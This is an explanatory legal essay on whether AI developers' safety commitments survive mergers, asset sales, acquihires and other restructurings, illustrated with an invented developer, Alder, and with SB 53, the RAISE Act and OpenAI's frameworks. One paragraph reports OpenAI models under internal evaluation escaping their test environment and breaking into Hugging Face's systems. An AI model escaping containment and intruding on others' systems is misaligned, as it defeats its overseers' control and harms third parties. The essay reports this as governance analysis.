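# Successor, affiliate and anti-avoidance clauses for AI safety commitments

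## What can happen to a safety commitment when a company is restructured

Successor, affiliate and anti-avoidance clauses are legal terms meant to keep an obligation in force when the company that owes it changes owner, sells its assets, or moves its business into another company. A successor clause extends the obligation to whoever takes over the business. An affiliate clause extends it to companies under the same control. An anti-avoidance clause makes an arrangement ineffective if it follows the letter of the obligation but defeats its purpose. Lenders and tax authorities have long relied on such terms. Their use for AI safety commitments is newer. These commitments are a developer's stated promises about how it will test, secure, release or withhold AI models.

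Most large developers have made promises of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies as of December 2025. Nine of the policies set conditions for halting plans to deploy a model, and eight set conditions for halting development. OpenAI's, for example, states that "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. If that commitment is legally binding, it binds whichever entity or entities "we" refers to.

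### Why the promise and the work can part

A corporation is a legal person that owns property, signs contracts and owes money in its own name. *Domination of a Subsidiary* (1999) explains that, under US law, a corporation is responsible for its own obligations, whether they arise from a contract, a statute or a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence). Its shareholders are not ordinarily liable for its debts, and they do not own its assets. In *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that owning shares in a subsidiary does not by itself give a parent company title to the subsidiary's assets.

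Outsiders are even further removed from a company's contracts. In *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002), the restaurant chain had required each employee to sign an agreement to arbitrate employment disputes. It fired a man after he had a seizure, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces disability law in the workplace, sued. Waffle House asked the courts to stop the suit or send it to arbitration. The Supreme Court sided with the EEOC, partly because the agency had never signed the agreement and "a contract cannot bind a nonparty" (quoted by the State Bar of Michigan).

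*The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a company as a function of its assets, its people and its legal structure. A safety commitment attaches to the legal structure, but the risk it addresses comes from the assets and the people: the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the code, the computing power, and the staff who know how to build the next model. By default, nothing ties these assets and people to the company that made the commitment. Staff can resign, and because weights are a file, a buyer can take a copy while the seller keeps the original.

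Even before a restructuring, it may be unclear which legal entity made the promise. Chatman (2021) points out in *Corporate Family Matters* that companies the public knows by one name are usually groups of separate entities, and she counts 739 in the concert company Live Nation. US law does not recognise the group as a legal form of its own. A policy published under a brand name could commit one company in the group while another holds the model weights.

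However, legislators, judges and the people who draft contracts can disregard the separation between a corporation and its shareholders when they have a reason to. Pargendler (2024) accuses lawyers of conflating two meanings of "separateness". A corporation holds its own rights and duties, but it does not follow that the law must insulate its shareholders in every context.

### The basic transactions

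In a share sale, the owners of a company sell their shares, and the company keeps its property, staff and contracts. In an asset sale, the company sells things it owns. Open Casebook's *Mergers & Acquisitions* (2024) gives the example of a lemonade stand, where someone who wants the business can buy the lemons, the sugar and the table. The buyer takes on the liabilities it agrees to take on, plus any that state law imposes, and the seller still owes its other debts, as UpCounsel's *Mergers and Acquisitions Law* notes.

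A merger combines two companies into one. Under section 259 of the Delaware Code (2025), which applies to many large US companies, all "debts, liabilities and duties" of the merging companies attach to the surviving company, and others can enforce them as if that company had incurred them. A merger is therefore the easy case for a safety commitment, provided the commitment was already a legal duty.

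A merger is often more convenient than an asset sale. According to Open Casebook, an asset sale requires transferring assets individually, while a merger usually needs only an agreement and the approval of both companies' boards and shareholders. The work of transferring assets deters a manufacturer with thousands of machines and contracts much more than an AI developer, whose most valuable asset may be a single file.

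A subsidiary is a company controlled by another company, its parent. Sister companies have the same parent. A joint venture is a business that two or more firms own together for a common project. According to Mondaq's *Environmental Law Bulletin*, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) that a parent is liable for its subsidiary's pollution only if a court "pierces the corporate veil" (disregards the separate company to reach its owner) or if the parent itself operated the polluting facility. Otherwise, *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2019) notes, the parent does not bear clean-up costs beyond the value of the subsidiary's assets. A developer that put its riskiest model in a thinly funded subsidiary could hope for similar protection.

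A covenant is a promise in a contract to do something or not to do it. Thomson Reuters' *Asset purchase agreement key terms and conditions* describes covenants that the parties to a sale agree to fulfil after the deal closes. A buyer of model weights could, for instance, promise not to release the model until it has been tested. Someone has to ask for this covenant before the sale, while the buyer still needs the seller's signature.

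### Four forms of commitment

A published policy is a company's statement to the public. The company can usually change it without anyone else's consent (all twelve policies in METR's survey provide for updates), and it is doubtful whether anyone can enforce it. The pledges that sixteen companies made at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024 also belong in this category, because the companies agreed to publish such policies.

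A contract binds the company to a particular counterparty, such as an investor, customer or cloud supplier. The counterparty can sue to enforce the contract, and the company ordinarily needs the counterparty's consent to change it.

An undertaking to a public authority is a promise that a company makes to a regulator or an attorney general, often in exchange for an approval or the end of an investigation. The authority decides whether to enforce it.

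A statutory duty applies to anyone who fits the statute's description, whether or not they agreed to it. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires a "large frontier developer" to write its own safety framework for its models, publish it and comply with it.

After a restructuring, the value of a commitment in any form depends on whether it binds whoever takes over the work, who can enforce it, and what follows a breach. The consequence could be damages, a court order, a fine, or only bad publicity.

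### The Alder example

Alder Labs is an invented company with one safety commitment. It promises not to release a model above a stated capability threshold until an outside evaluator has confirmed the model's safeguards. Alder has just trained a model above the threshold, and the evaluator has not yet confirmed its safeguards. The seven restructurings below all start from this position.

1. Alder's shareholders sell their shares to a new owner. Only the shares move. The weights, the staff, the computing and the promise stay with Alder, which owes exactly what it owed the day before. But the new owner now chooses the board, and the board can rewrite a published policy.

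2. Alder sells the weights to another company, Birch. The model moves. The staff and the promise stay, perhaps with a copy of the weights. Birch has promised nothing, and whether Alder has broken its word depends on whether "release" includes a private sale to one buyer.

3. A sister company, or a joint venture in which Alder holds 49%, trains the next model. Staff, code and computing move across. Alder keeps the promise and the old model. It can say truthfully that it never released the new one, because the new one was never Alder's.

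4. A rival hires the team and takes a licence to the model. The people move, along with a right to use the weights. Alder keeps its shareholders, its promise, and ownership of a model that it may no longer have the staff to run.

5. Alder outsources the running of its model to a cloud partner. Copies of the weights and much of the day-to-day control move to the partner's data centres, while ownership and the promise stay with Alder. If the partner opens the model to customers early, the two companies can argue over which of them released it.

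6. Over two years Alder makes a series of small transfers to one recipient: a licence to some code, a dozen engineers, a lease on computing, finally the weights. No single step looks like the sale of a business. By the end the recipient has the work and Alder has the promise.

7. Alder runs out of money, and an insolvency sale follows. The buyer takes the weights and the equipment. The promise stays behind with a company that has little left to pay a claim and may soon cease to exist.

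The sale to Birch shows why the three questions need separate answers. Suppose Alder had made its promise in a contract with an investor. If the sale broke that contract, the investor could sue Alder, and a court may award damages. But the model is now on Birch's servers, so an order forbidding Alder to release it would not stop Birch. A court could enforce the promise against Birch only if Birch were bound by it, for example because Birch had agreed to it or because the law treats Birch as Alder's successor. Damages paid to the investor would also do little to repair any harm to the public from a dangerous release.

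Alder's promise also covers only release, not internal use, and restructuring widens that gap. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds a similar weakness in the 2025 US and EU rules, which focus mainly on systems that outside users can reach, although companies may first use highly capable systems for their own research. A sister company could use an untested model in its own research for months without releasing anything.

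### Hiring the team and licensing the model

The fourth restructuring on the list has already happened in the AI industry. In March 2024 nearly all of the seventy employees of Inflection AI, a chatbot startup, resigned to join Microsoft. *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman 2026) recounts that Microsoft paid $620 million for a licence to Inflection's technology and another $30 million for an agreement not to sue. Inflection appointed new leaders and began selling its technology to businesses, while its old mission continued inside Microsoft. Hutchinson quotes Inflection's chief operating officer as saying "We are a wholly independent company", which was legally correct. A safety commitment made by Inflection would therefore, by default, have stayed with Inflection.

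The $30 million paid for a waiver of legal rights over the mass hiring, and according to Hutchinson, the investors gave up their right to sue. A developer makes a safety commitment for the public's benefit, but the public usually has no legal claim to enforce or to sell in this way.

Amazon made a similar deal with Adept in June 2024, and Google made one with Character.AI that August for $2.7 billion. Google also hired the top staff of the coding startup Windsurf and took a nonexclusive licence to some of its technology, Tech Brew (2025) reported, and another startup, Cognition, then agreed to buy the rest of the company. Daily Journal's *Tech giants sidestep antitrust scrutiny with 'reverse acquihires' to snag AI talent* (2026) reports that Meta and Nvidia had also used the method by January 2026.

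Hutchinson attributes these deals to the importance of speed and to antitrust law, which focuses more on whether legal control of a business changes hands than on what the buyer actually obtains. If so, the loss of a safety commitment would be a side effect. Fridman thinks existing law can cover such deals. The Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify regulators of large acquisitions in advance, and she argues that a startup's know-how and business information are assets that the hiring company acquires. Regulators have not yet established this. The Federal Trade Commission opened inquiries into the Inflection and Adept deals, but Hutchinson writes that both appear to have stalled.

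### Regulating the developer or the model

Company boundaries matter even more if the law places its duties on developers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make a serious case that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to the large companies that build it, instead of to particular models or uses. Their sample statute covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on the relevant research and development.

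Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly criticize the training-compute threshold, which subjects a model to regulation once its training exceeds a set number of calculations, commonly 10^26. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, almost certainly fell below that threshold but outperformed many larger frontier models in coding and mathematics. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also cites the compute used in the first phase of training as an example of how a proxy can go wrong. A regulator could revise the number, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to remain a poor guide as long as capability also comes from other sources, such as the computing a model uses while it answers.

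Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers do not lie in any one model. A developer might guard an algorithmic secret badly, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check. A capable agent without sensitive biological data and a weak model that has it might each be tolerable alone but dangerous together. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs rarely change in that way after leaving the factory, which is why drug regulation can attach to the product.

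Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), object that thresholds based on company properties may cover huge firms from other industries that are only exploring AI, though a test that counts only AI research spending is less likely to do this. The Center for Data Innovation prefers to keep regulating models and let the definition of a regulated model evolve, as the EU's AI Act allows. Dangerous capabilities may also spread to smaller companies behind the frontier, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this problem.

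The objection most relevant to Alder is that a developer could divide its spending among several companies so that none crosses the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has tools against this, such as veil piercing and the common-control tests of banking regulation, and that bad-faith attempts would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. Their reply is persuasive for the sister company, because SB 53 already includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates, the companies under common control with it, when applying the $500 million annual revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

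The reply is much weaker for Birch, which is not affiliated with Alder. If Birch buys finished weights and does little research of its own, it can stay below a $1 billion research threshold. It may also fall outside SB 53, which, as the National Law Review summarises it, defines a frontier developer as a person that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A rule that attached to the model itself could reach Birch, because a sale doesn't change the weights. It would do less about the rival that hires Alder's team, because the team's know-how isn't in the weights. But a rival with the money for such a deal may well be above the spending threshold already.

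## Whether a published safety policy binds anyone

Alder could try to bind a buyer like Birch in advance by adding a sentence to its published policy: "This policy binds any successor to Alder's business and anyone who acquires its models." Under ordinary contract law, there is a strong case that this sentence would have no effect.

### The argument from contract law

The argument has four premises. A contract needs at least two parties, but Alder addressed its policy to the world and nobody accepted it. A contract also needs consideration, which means each side must give or promise something in exchange, and nobody gave Alder anything for the policy. Alder kept the right to amend the policy, so it can take back anything it promised (lawyers call such a promise illusory). Finally, Birch never agreed to the sentence, and a contract cannot bind a nonparty, as the Supreme Court held in *Waffle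 House*. If all four premises are true, the sentence binds neither Alder nor Birch.

Courts have found contracts in documents that a company issued on its own, most often employee handbooks, on the theory that staff accept the terms by continuing to work. *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) concerned a telephone company's written policy of job security for its managers, which had become part of their employment contracts. The California Supreme Court held that the company could still end the policy unilaterally if the policy had run for a reasonable time, the company gave reasonable notice, and employees kept any vested benefits. An Alder engineer might therefore have a contract claim, but perhaps only until Alder gave notice.

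The premise about Birch is much harder to overcome. Even if a court found a contract between Alder and its staff, Birch would have signed nothing. A buyer sometimes inherits a seller's obligations under the law of successor liability, but a seller cannot make this happen by declaring it in its own policy.

A better clause would have Alder promise not to transfer a model to anyone who has not first agreed in writing to the same testing rule. This promise covers only Alder's own conduct, so it does not need Birch's consent. If Alder keeps it, Birch must enter a contract to follow the rule before receiving the model. The clause's reliability then depends on whether anyone can enforce it against Alder.

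### Reliance and third-party rights

Promissory estoppel allows a court to enforce a promise that lacks consideration. The promisor must have had reason to expect that someone would rely on the promise, someone must have relied on it, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. A researcher who turned down another job because of Alder's policy might have a claim. So might the outside evaluator, if it hired staff for tests that Alder had promised to commission.

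Members of the public are in a worse position, since most have never read the policy or relied on it. It is also hard to call reliance reasonable when the company reserved the right to amend the policy. Even where reliance is reasonable, a court can limit the remedy to what justice requires, so the evaluator might recover its hiring costs while the release went ahead.

A successor clause would strengthen only the claim against Alder, which could no longer argue that nobody should have expected its promise to outlast a sale. A claim against Birch, the buyer, would have to rest on Birch's own promises, for instance if it told customers after the purchase that Alder's policy still applied.

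Another possible reply is that the public is a third-party beneficiary, a person who can sue on a contract between others because the parties meant that person to benefit. A policy alone is not a contract, so this reply depends on a separate one. There may well be one, since a large customer, for example, could have insisted on a term requiring Alder to follow its published policy.

Even then, courts are reluctant to let the general public sue. In *Moch v. Rensselaer Water* (1928), a water company had contracted with a city to supply its fire hydrants. A warehouse burned down after the company failed to provide enough water, and New York's highest court held that the owner could not sue on the city's contract. Alder's neighbours would face the same difficulty.

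A successor clause could be most useful in a sale, if the lawyers put it in the sale agreement instead of the policy. Birch, the buyer, would promise Alder, the seller, to honour the testing rule, and the agreement would entitle the evaluator or a safety nonprofit to enforce that promise. Otherwise only Alder could sue Birch, and Alder may have little reason to once it has been paid.

### Deception and securities claims

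Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and the commission can enforce it without a contract. To prove deception, the commission must show that a statement is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.

The commission has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, which, much like safety policies, are unilateral and amendable. Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme, had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent. It then rented the information out and rewrote its policy to allow this. In 2004 the commission charged, among other things, that applying the new policy to information already collected was an unfair practice. Gateway settled, so no court ruled on the theory, but the case suggests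 a limit on the power to amend that is hard to find in contract law.

The analogy with AI safety is imperfect because Gateway's customers handed over their data on certain terms, while Alder's users gave nothing comparable in return for the testing promise. The commission would have to show that the promise affected whether people used or paid for the product. Only the commission can sue under section 5, though many state consumer laws allow private suits.

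A successor clause would make Alder easier to sue. If Alder tells the public that its policy will still apply to its models after they are sold, and then sells the weights without conditions, it has misled people. Birch, the buyer, could also be liable if it kept offering the model under Alder's name with Alder's policy still posted, because it would then be making the claim itself.

Investors can also sue under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud. They must show that a company knowingly or recklessly misled them about a material fact and that they lost money as a result. Companies commonly reply that the statement was "puffery", praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. This defence often succeeds for codes of conduct. Investors sued Hewlett-Packard over its ethics code, saying its chief executive had been breaking it. A federal appeals court rejected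 the suit in 2017, reasoning that such a code is inherently aspirational. The defence was less successful for Massey Energy, whose West Virginia mine exploded in 2010, killing 29 people. In 2012 a federal judge allowed investors to pursue claims over the company's statements about mine safety.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks from its models, contains both kinds of statement. "We build for safety at every step" is close to puffery. The framework also has a much more concrete rule, that OpenAI will halt further development of a model at a "Critical" capability threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. To prove that breaking such a promise was fraud, investors would have to show that the company never meant to keep it, or that it claimed to be following the rule when it knew it was not.

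A successor clause is concrete, so a company sued under securities law would have a weak defense if it called the clause puffery. But securities damages compensate investors for their losses. If Alder sells its weights to Birch at a good price, its shareholders may gain from the broken promise, and they would then have no losses to recover.

### The statutory duty to follow one's own framework

For the largest developers, statute now fills much of the gap left by contract law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to follow its own framework, whether or not anyone accepted the framework, paid for it or relied on it. If the developer fails to comply, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to a materially false or misleading statement about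 compliance, unless the developer made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes almost the same duty as California's statute, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Private parties cannot use either statute to sue over a broken framework, because California reserves the penalty action to its attorney general and New York's Act creates no private right of action.

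The fines are small for the companies concerned. At the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" developer, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the leading developers have far higher revenues. A developer could decide that an early release was worth the fine, though a finding that it had broken its own safety rules might harm it more than the payment.

The more serious weakness is that both statutes let a developer amend its framework. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not have to give advance notice or get anyone's approval. Neither legislature set a standard for an adequate justification. On a literal reading, Alder could drop the outside evaluation, release its model the next day, and publish its justification four weeks later.

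Alder would find it hard to hide the missing evaluation, because by the time of release it would have to publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the steps it took under its framework. The text does not settle whether a developer must follow the published version of its framework until it publishes another. A court might decide that it must, since the duties to publish a framework and to comply with it appear in the same sentence.

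A successor clause in a statutory framework would have some force while it remained there. If Alder's framework barred any transfer to a buyer who had not accepted the testing rule, an unconditional sale to Birch would be a violation by Alder. But Alder could delete the clause before the sale and cite the sale as its justification. Birch would owe nothing under Alder's framework, and whether the statutes applied to Birch would depend on its own training runs and revenue.

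SB 53 does help settle whether a private sale counts as a release, which Alder's promise left open. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Handing the weights to Birch for commercial use appears to fit this definition. Alder would then have to publish a transparency report no later than the handover, even if the public never used the model.

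### OpenAI's two frameworks

SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address, from capability thresholds to internal use, but mostly leaves the developer to decide what to promise on each. Because the framework exposes the company to penalties, the company has a reason to promise less there than in its other policies.

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as its framework under SB 53. The document also serves as the public summary of the framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI kept the *Preparedness Framework* in use alongside it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general, called the new document "watered-down" and listed four things in the older one that the new one lacks or weakens.

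The texts support most of this criticism. The *Governance Framework* defines its highest tier of cyber risk in almost the same words that the older *Preparedness Framework* uses for a Critical capability, but it does not require OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches that tier. OpenAI commits only to not deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The *Preparedness Framework* also covers significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally, while the *Governance Framework* applies to external deployments and only "in some cases" to internal ones. The *Preparedness Framework* makes the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, responsible for judging whether safeguards are sufficient, though company leaders make the final decision. The *Governance Framework* gives the group a vaguer, mostly advisory role.

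The coalition is less convincing on outside testing, because the older document's commitment applies only if OpenAI itself considers the testing warranted and suitable testers are available. The coalition treats that commitment as firm and contrasts it with the newer document, under which OpenAI "may" seek outside input.

The coalition is right that OpenAI promises to do less in the newer *Governance Framework* than in the *Preparedness Framework*, but the newer document is broader in some respects. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas OpenAI's 2025 threshold was death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Governance Framework* also covers harmful manipulation, which the *Preparedness Framework* leaves to other policies.

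When it released the new document, before the coalition published its criticism, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. This answers the suggestion that OpenAI had abandoned the older policy, but not the coalition's legal point, because practices that go beyond the law are the easiest to drop without a penalty.

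A court might not accept the separation. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the *Preparedness Framework* fits that description. OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together" describe its practices, and refers readers to the older one for details of how it governs deployment. The attorney general could argue that both form part of OpenAI's framework, whatever their titles. OpenAI would presumably reply that the statute requires one framework and that it has identified which document that is. In either case, SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them.

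The distinction became a practical matter in July 2026, when OpenAI models under internal evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The *Governance Framework* is least useful at this stage, before a model is released. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any model reached that threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that the update had not yet been made.

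OpenAI paused some training and evaluation and added protections. But according to Not For Private Gain, it then designated Astra as having Critical cyber capabilities without first updating the framework to specify the safeguards such a model required. If the policy had been a contract, the other party could have asked a court whether the improvised protections satisfied the rule on halting development. Because it was not, OpenAI largely judged its own compliance.

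A company may keep a promise even if nobody can enforce it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model advances to each new stage, and states that the company held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These decisions are costly, and a new owner could reverse most of them by changing the policy.

The *Governance Framework* contains no clause on successors, mergers or affiliates. It names OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible for SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited as responsible for the European code. This makes clear who "we" are, which many policies leave vague, but does not establish who is responsible if the models move to a third company. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that any developer may copy, has a section on updating the framework but none on a sale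 or merger. Developers have had little legal reason to add one, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require a framework to cover a change of ownership.

### Promises made to the White House

Some commitments create no legal duty even though they are made to a government. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, including commitments to test models before release and protect unreleased weights. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what the sixteen companies had done to meet them.

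The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched each of the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024, and gave a point for an indicator only if those publications showed that the company had met it. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

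Wang and colleagues measured how far an outsider could verify that companies had kept their commitments. For weight security, an outsider could verify almost nothing, which would make it hard to check whether a buyer has kept up the seller's precautions. A company that scored zero may still have kept its word, since most of the commitments did not require disclosure and companies may have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret. A high score also doesn't show that the commitments changed anything, because the company might have done the same without them.

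Inflection and Microsoft had both signed the commitments in July 2023, so when Microsoft hired Inflection's team in 2024, the team happened to move from one signatory to another. Adept and Character.AI, which also lost staff to hiring deals that year, had never signed.

The wording can also let a model fall outside the commitments when it is sold. For the companies that joined in September 2023, the White House limited the commitments to models more powerful than the most advanced one produced by "the company making the commitment". Suppose that Alder had signed on those terms and then sold its new model to a larger signatory that already had a more powerful one. The commitments would have covered the model at Alder but not at the buyer, even though both companies had made the same promise and the weights had not changed.

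Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and describes leading developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design of the six. He included them anyway because, in his view, they are what governs the most capable systems in practice.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. A signatory could still face a securities claim for telling investors that it had appointed an auditor when it had not. A company that bought a signatory's models would inherit no legal duty from the accord, because the accord placed none on the signatory.

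## Successors and assigns: who inherits a promise

Commercial contracts often end with a sentence binding the parties and their "successors and assigns". A successor takes over a party's business, while an assign receives a contract right or an asset from a party. Suppose Alder had promised an investor, in a contract with this sentence, that it would wait for the outside evaluator before releasing its model. The sentence would seem to require whoever ends up with the model to wait as well.

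The sentence does not bind Birch, the company that buys Alder's weights, because Birch never agreed to it. If the investor merges into a larger fund, the sentence does help the fund show that it can enforce Alder's promise. It also weakens any argument by Alder that the promise was personal and ended with a merger. Under ordinary contract law, Alder may delegate the task, but it stays liable until the investor agrees to release it.

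### What passes by default

If Birch absorbed Alder in a Delaware merger, Alder's duties would pass to Birch by statute, whether or not the contract mentioned successors.

By contrast, a company that buys all of another's assets is generally not responsible for the seller's debts or liabilities. The US Supreme Court stated this rule in a footnote to *Golden State Bottling v. NLRB* (1973) and listed three exceptions. The buyer is liable if it expressly or impliedly agreed to assume the obligations, if it is merely a continuation of the seller, or if the parties made the deal to escape liability. Courts commonly add a fourth exception, the de facto merger, for a deal that the parties call an asset sale but that has the effects of a merger. Typically the seller's shareholders receive shares in the buyer, and the seller then dissolves.

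Birch probably fits none of these. It pays cash, so Alder's shareholders get no stake in it and there is no de facto merger. Alder carries on under its own directors, and courts usually find a mere continuation only where the same owners run the same business through a new company. The exception for escaping liability mostly concerns sellers who put assets beyond their creditors' reach, and Birch could answer that it paid a fair price. The remaining exception is agreement, which a court might infer if, say, Birch took over Alder's contract with the evaluator and told customers that the tests would go ahead, but Birch can avoid this by staying silent.

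The rival that hires Alder's team fits the exceptions even less. It gains employees and a licence, while Alder still formally owns nearly everything it owned before.

### Naming successors in an order

A public authority might hope to bind successors more effectively by naming them in an order. The leading decision on this is the US Supreme Court's *Regal Knitwear Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1945). The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, routinely addressed its orders to an employer and "its officers, agents, successors and assigns". Regal Knitwear wanted "successors and assigns" removed. Six federal appeals courts had upheld the Board's authority to include those words. A seventh had struck them out, but accepted that an order could bind some successors without them.

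Justice Robert Jackson, writing for a six-to-three majority, suspected that the phrase came from land-transfer jargon and that lawyers used it out of habit. The Court let the words stay but gave them almost no effect. Under the federal rules of procedure, an injunction binds the parties, their agents and employees, and anyone with actual notice of the order who acts in concert with them. The Board could not widen this group by adding words to the order. Whether a particular buyer is in contempt "depends on an appraisal of his relations and behavior", Jackson wrote. A buyer that was a "disguised continuance of the old employer", as *Southport Petroleum Co v. National Labor Relations Board* (1942) put it, would be in contempt even if the order left the phrase out.

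Chief Justice Stone objected in dissent that the phrase threatened people over whom the court had no authority and could deter them from lawfully buying a business. For a safety commitment, some deterrence may be welcome, so the phrase is useful as a warning even though it doesn't bind anyone else. If a court had forbidden Alder and its "successors and assigns" to release the untested model, Birch's lawyers would probably ask the court to clarify the order before letting Birch buy, as Jackson suggested parties in doubt should do.

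### A buyer who knew

In *Golden State*, a soft-drink bottler fired Kenneth Baker, a driver-salesman, in 1963. The Board found that the company had fired him for union activity and ordered it to reinstate him with back pay. In 1968 All American Beverages, an independent buyer that had played no part in the firing, bought the business. The Supreme Court still unanimously upheld an order requiring All American to reinstate Baker and making both companies liable for his back pay.

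All American had continued the business without interruption, with largely the same workers and supervisors, and it had known about the order. The evidence that it knew was indirect. All American had bought the business on the condition that the manager who had fired Baker stay on, and the Board did not believe his testimony that he had kept the matter to himself. The Court thought the result fair because a buyer with notice can pay less for the business or make the seller promise to reimburse it. Golden State had made such a promise.

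This argument about price applies well to an AI developer. Alder's promise is public, so any buyer has notice of it. The buyer can also estimate the cost of an outside evaluation and deduct it from the purchase price.

The rest of the case is less helpful to Alder's investor, because the Court relied on the Board's statutory powers and the aims of labour law, and the investor can rely on neither. Baker had also suffered a wrong before the sale, and the Board had already ordered a remedy. The Court added that if Golden State had taken Baker back before selling, All American would have owed him no more than it owed any other employee. Alder has broken no promise when it sells its shares or loses its team, so a successor has no breach to remedy yet.

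Alder's promise is closer to the one in *NLRB v. Burns* (1972), which *Golden State* left intact. A security firm had replaced another at a plant and hired most of its guards. The new firm had to bargain with their union but did not have to follow the collective agreement its predecessor had signed. Like that agreement, a testing rule sets terms for future conduct, and the Court did not want to force such terms on a company that had never accepted them.

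A buyer can also stay outside the doctrine by hiring none of the seller's staff, as Birch does when it buys only a file. In *Howard Johnson v. Detroit Local Joint Executive Board* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that a company buying a restaurant and motor lodge was free not to hire any of the seller's employees, and that the union could not get around this by suing to compel arbitration.

### When the target survives

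A share sale raises a different problem because it creates no successor. The Delaware Court of Chancery extended the same logic to a common form of merger in *Meso Scale Diagnostics, LLC v. Roche Diagnostics GmbH* (2013). BioVeris owned patents on a technique for medical testing. In 2003 it joined an agreement with two Meso companies that barred each party from assigning its rights or obligations "by operation of law or otherwise" without the others' consent. In 2007 the drug company Roche bought BioVeris through a reverse triangular merger, in which the buyer sets up an empty subsidiary that merges into the target, and the target survives as a company that the buyer owns.

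Nobody asked the Meso companies for consent. Roche had a reason to prefer a structure that did not need it, because by Roche's account the Meso companies' founder had extracted $37.5 million for an earlier consent. The Meso companies sued, arguing that the merger was an assignment by operation of law. The court disagreed and dismissed this claim before trial. The law firm BakerHostetler quotes the court's central reasoning that a merger generally does not assign assets the surviving company owned before the merger and still owns afterwards. Another firm, Potter Anderson, writes in *Meso Scale Diagnostics, LLC v. Roche Diagnostics GmbH* that the ruling settled a question the same court had left open in 2011.

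If a new owner bought Alder this way, Alder would still owe its promise, as it would after a share sale. But neither a successor clause nor a ban on assignment would give the investor a say in who controls Alder. Morgan Lewis' *Delaware Chancery Court Holds That Reverse Triangular Merger Does Not Trigger Consent* concludes that licence drafters should recognise the limits of non-assignment clauses. An investor who wants that say has to name a change of control as a separate trigger.

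### European tests that follow the activity

European courts have developed tests that depend less on which company signed or what kind of deal it made. The central case in employment law is *Spijkers v. Benedik* (1986). A Dutch slaughterhouse had stopped trading and sold its premises and equipment. After several weeks, the buyer reopened it with all the employees except Mr Spijkers and one other. If this counted as the transfer of a business, the directive on employees' rights gave Spijkers a claim to his job under the new owner.

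The European Court of Justice held that a sale of assets is not enough by itself. The business must keep its identity, which national courts judge from all the circumstances:

- the type of business
- whether buildings and equipment moved
- the value of the intangible assets
- whether the new employer took on most of the staff
- whether the customers moved
- how similar the activity was before and after
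- how long any interruption lasted

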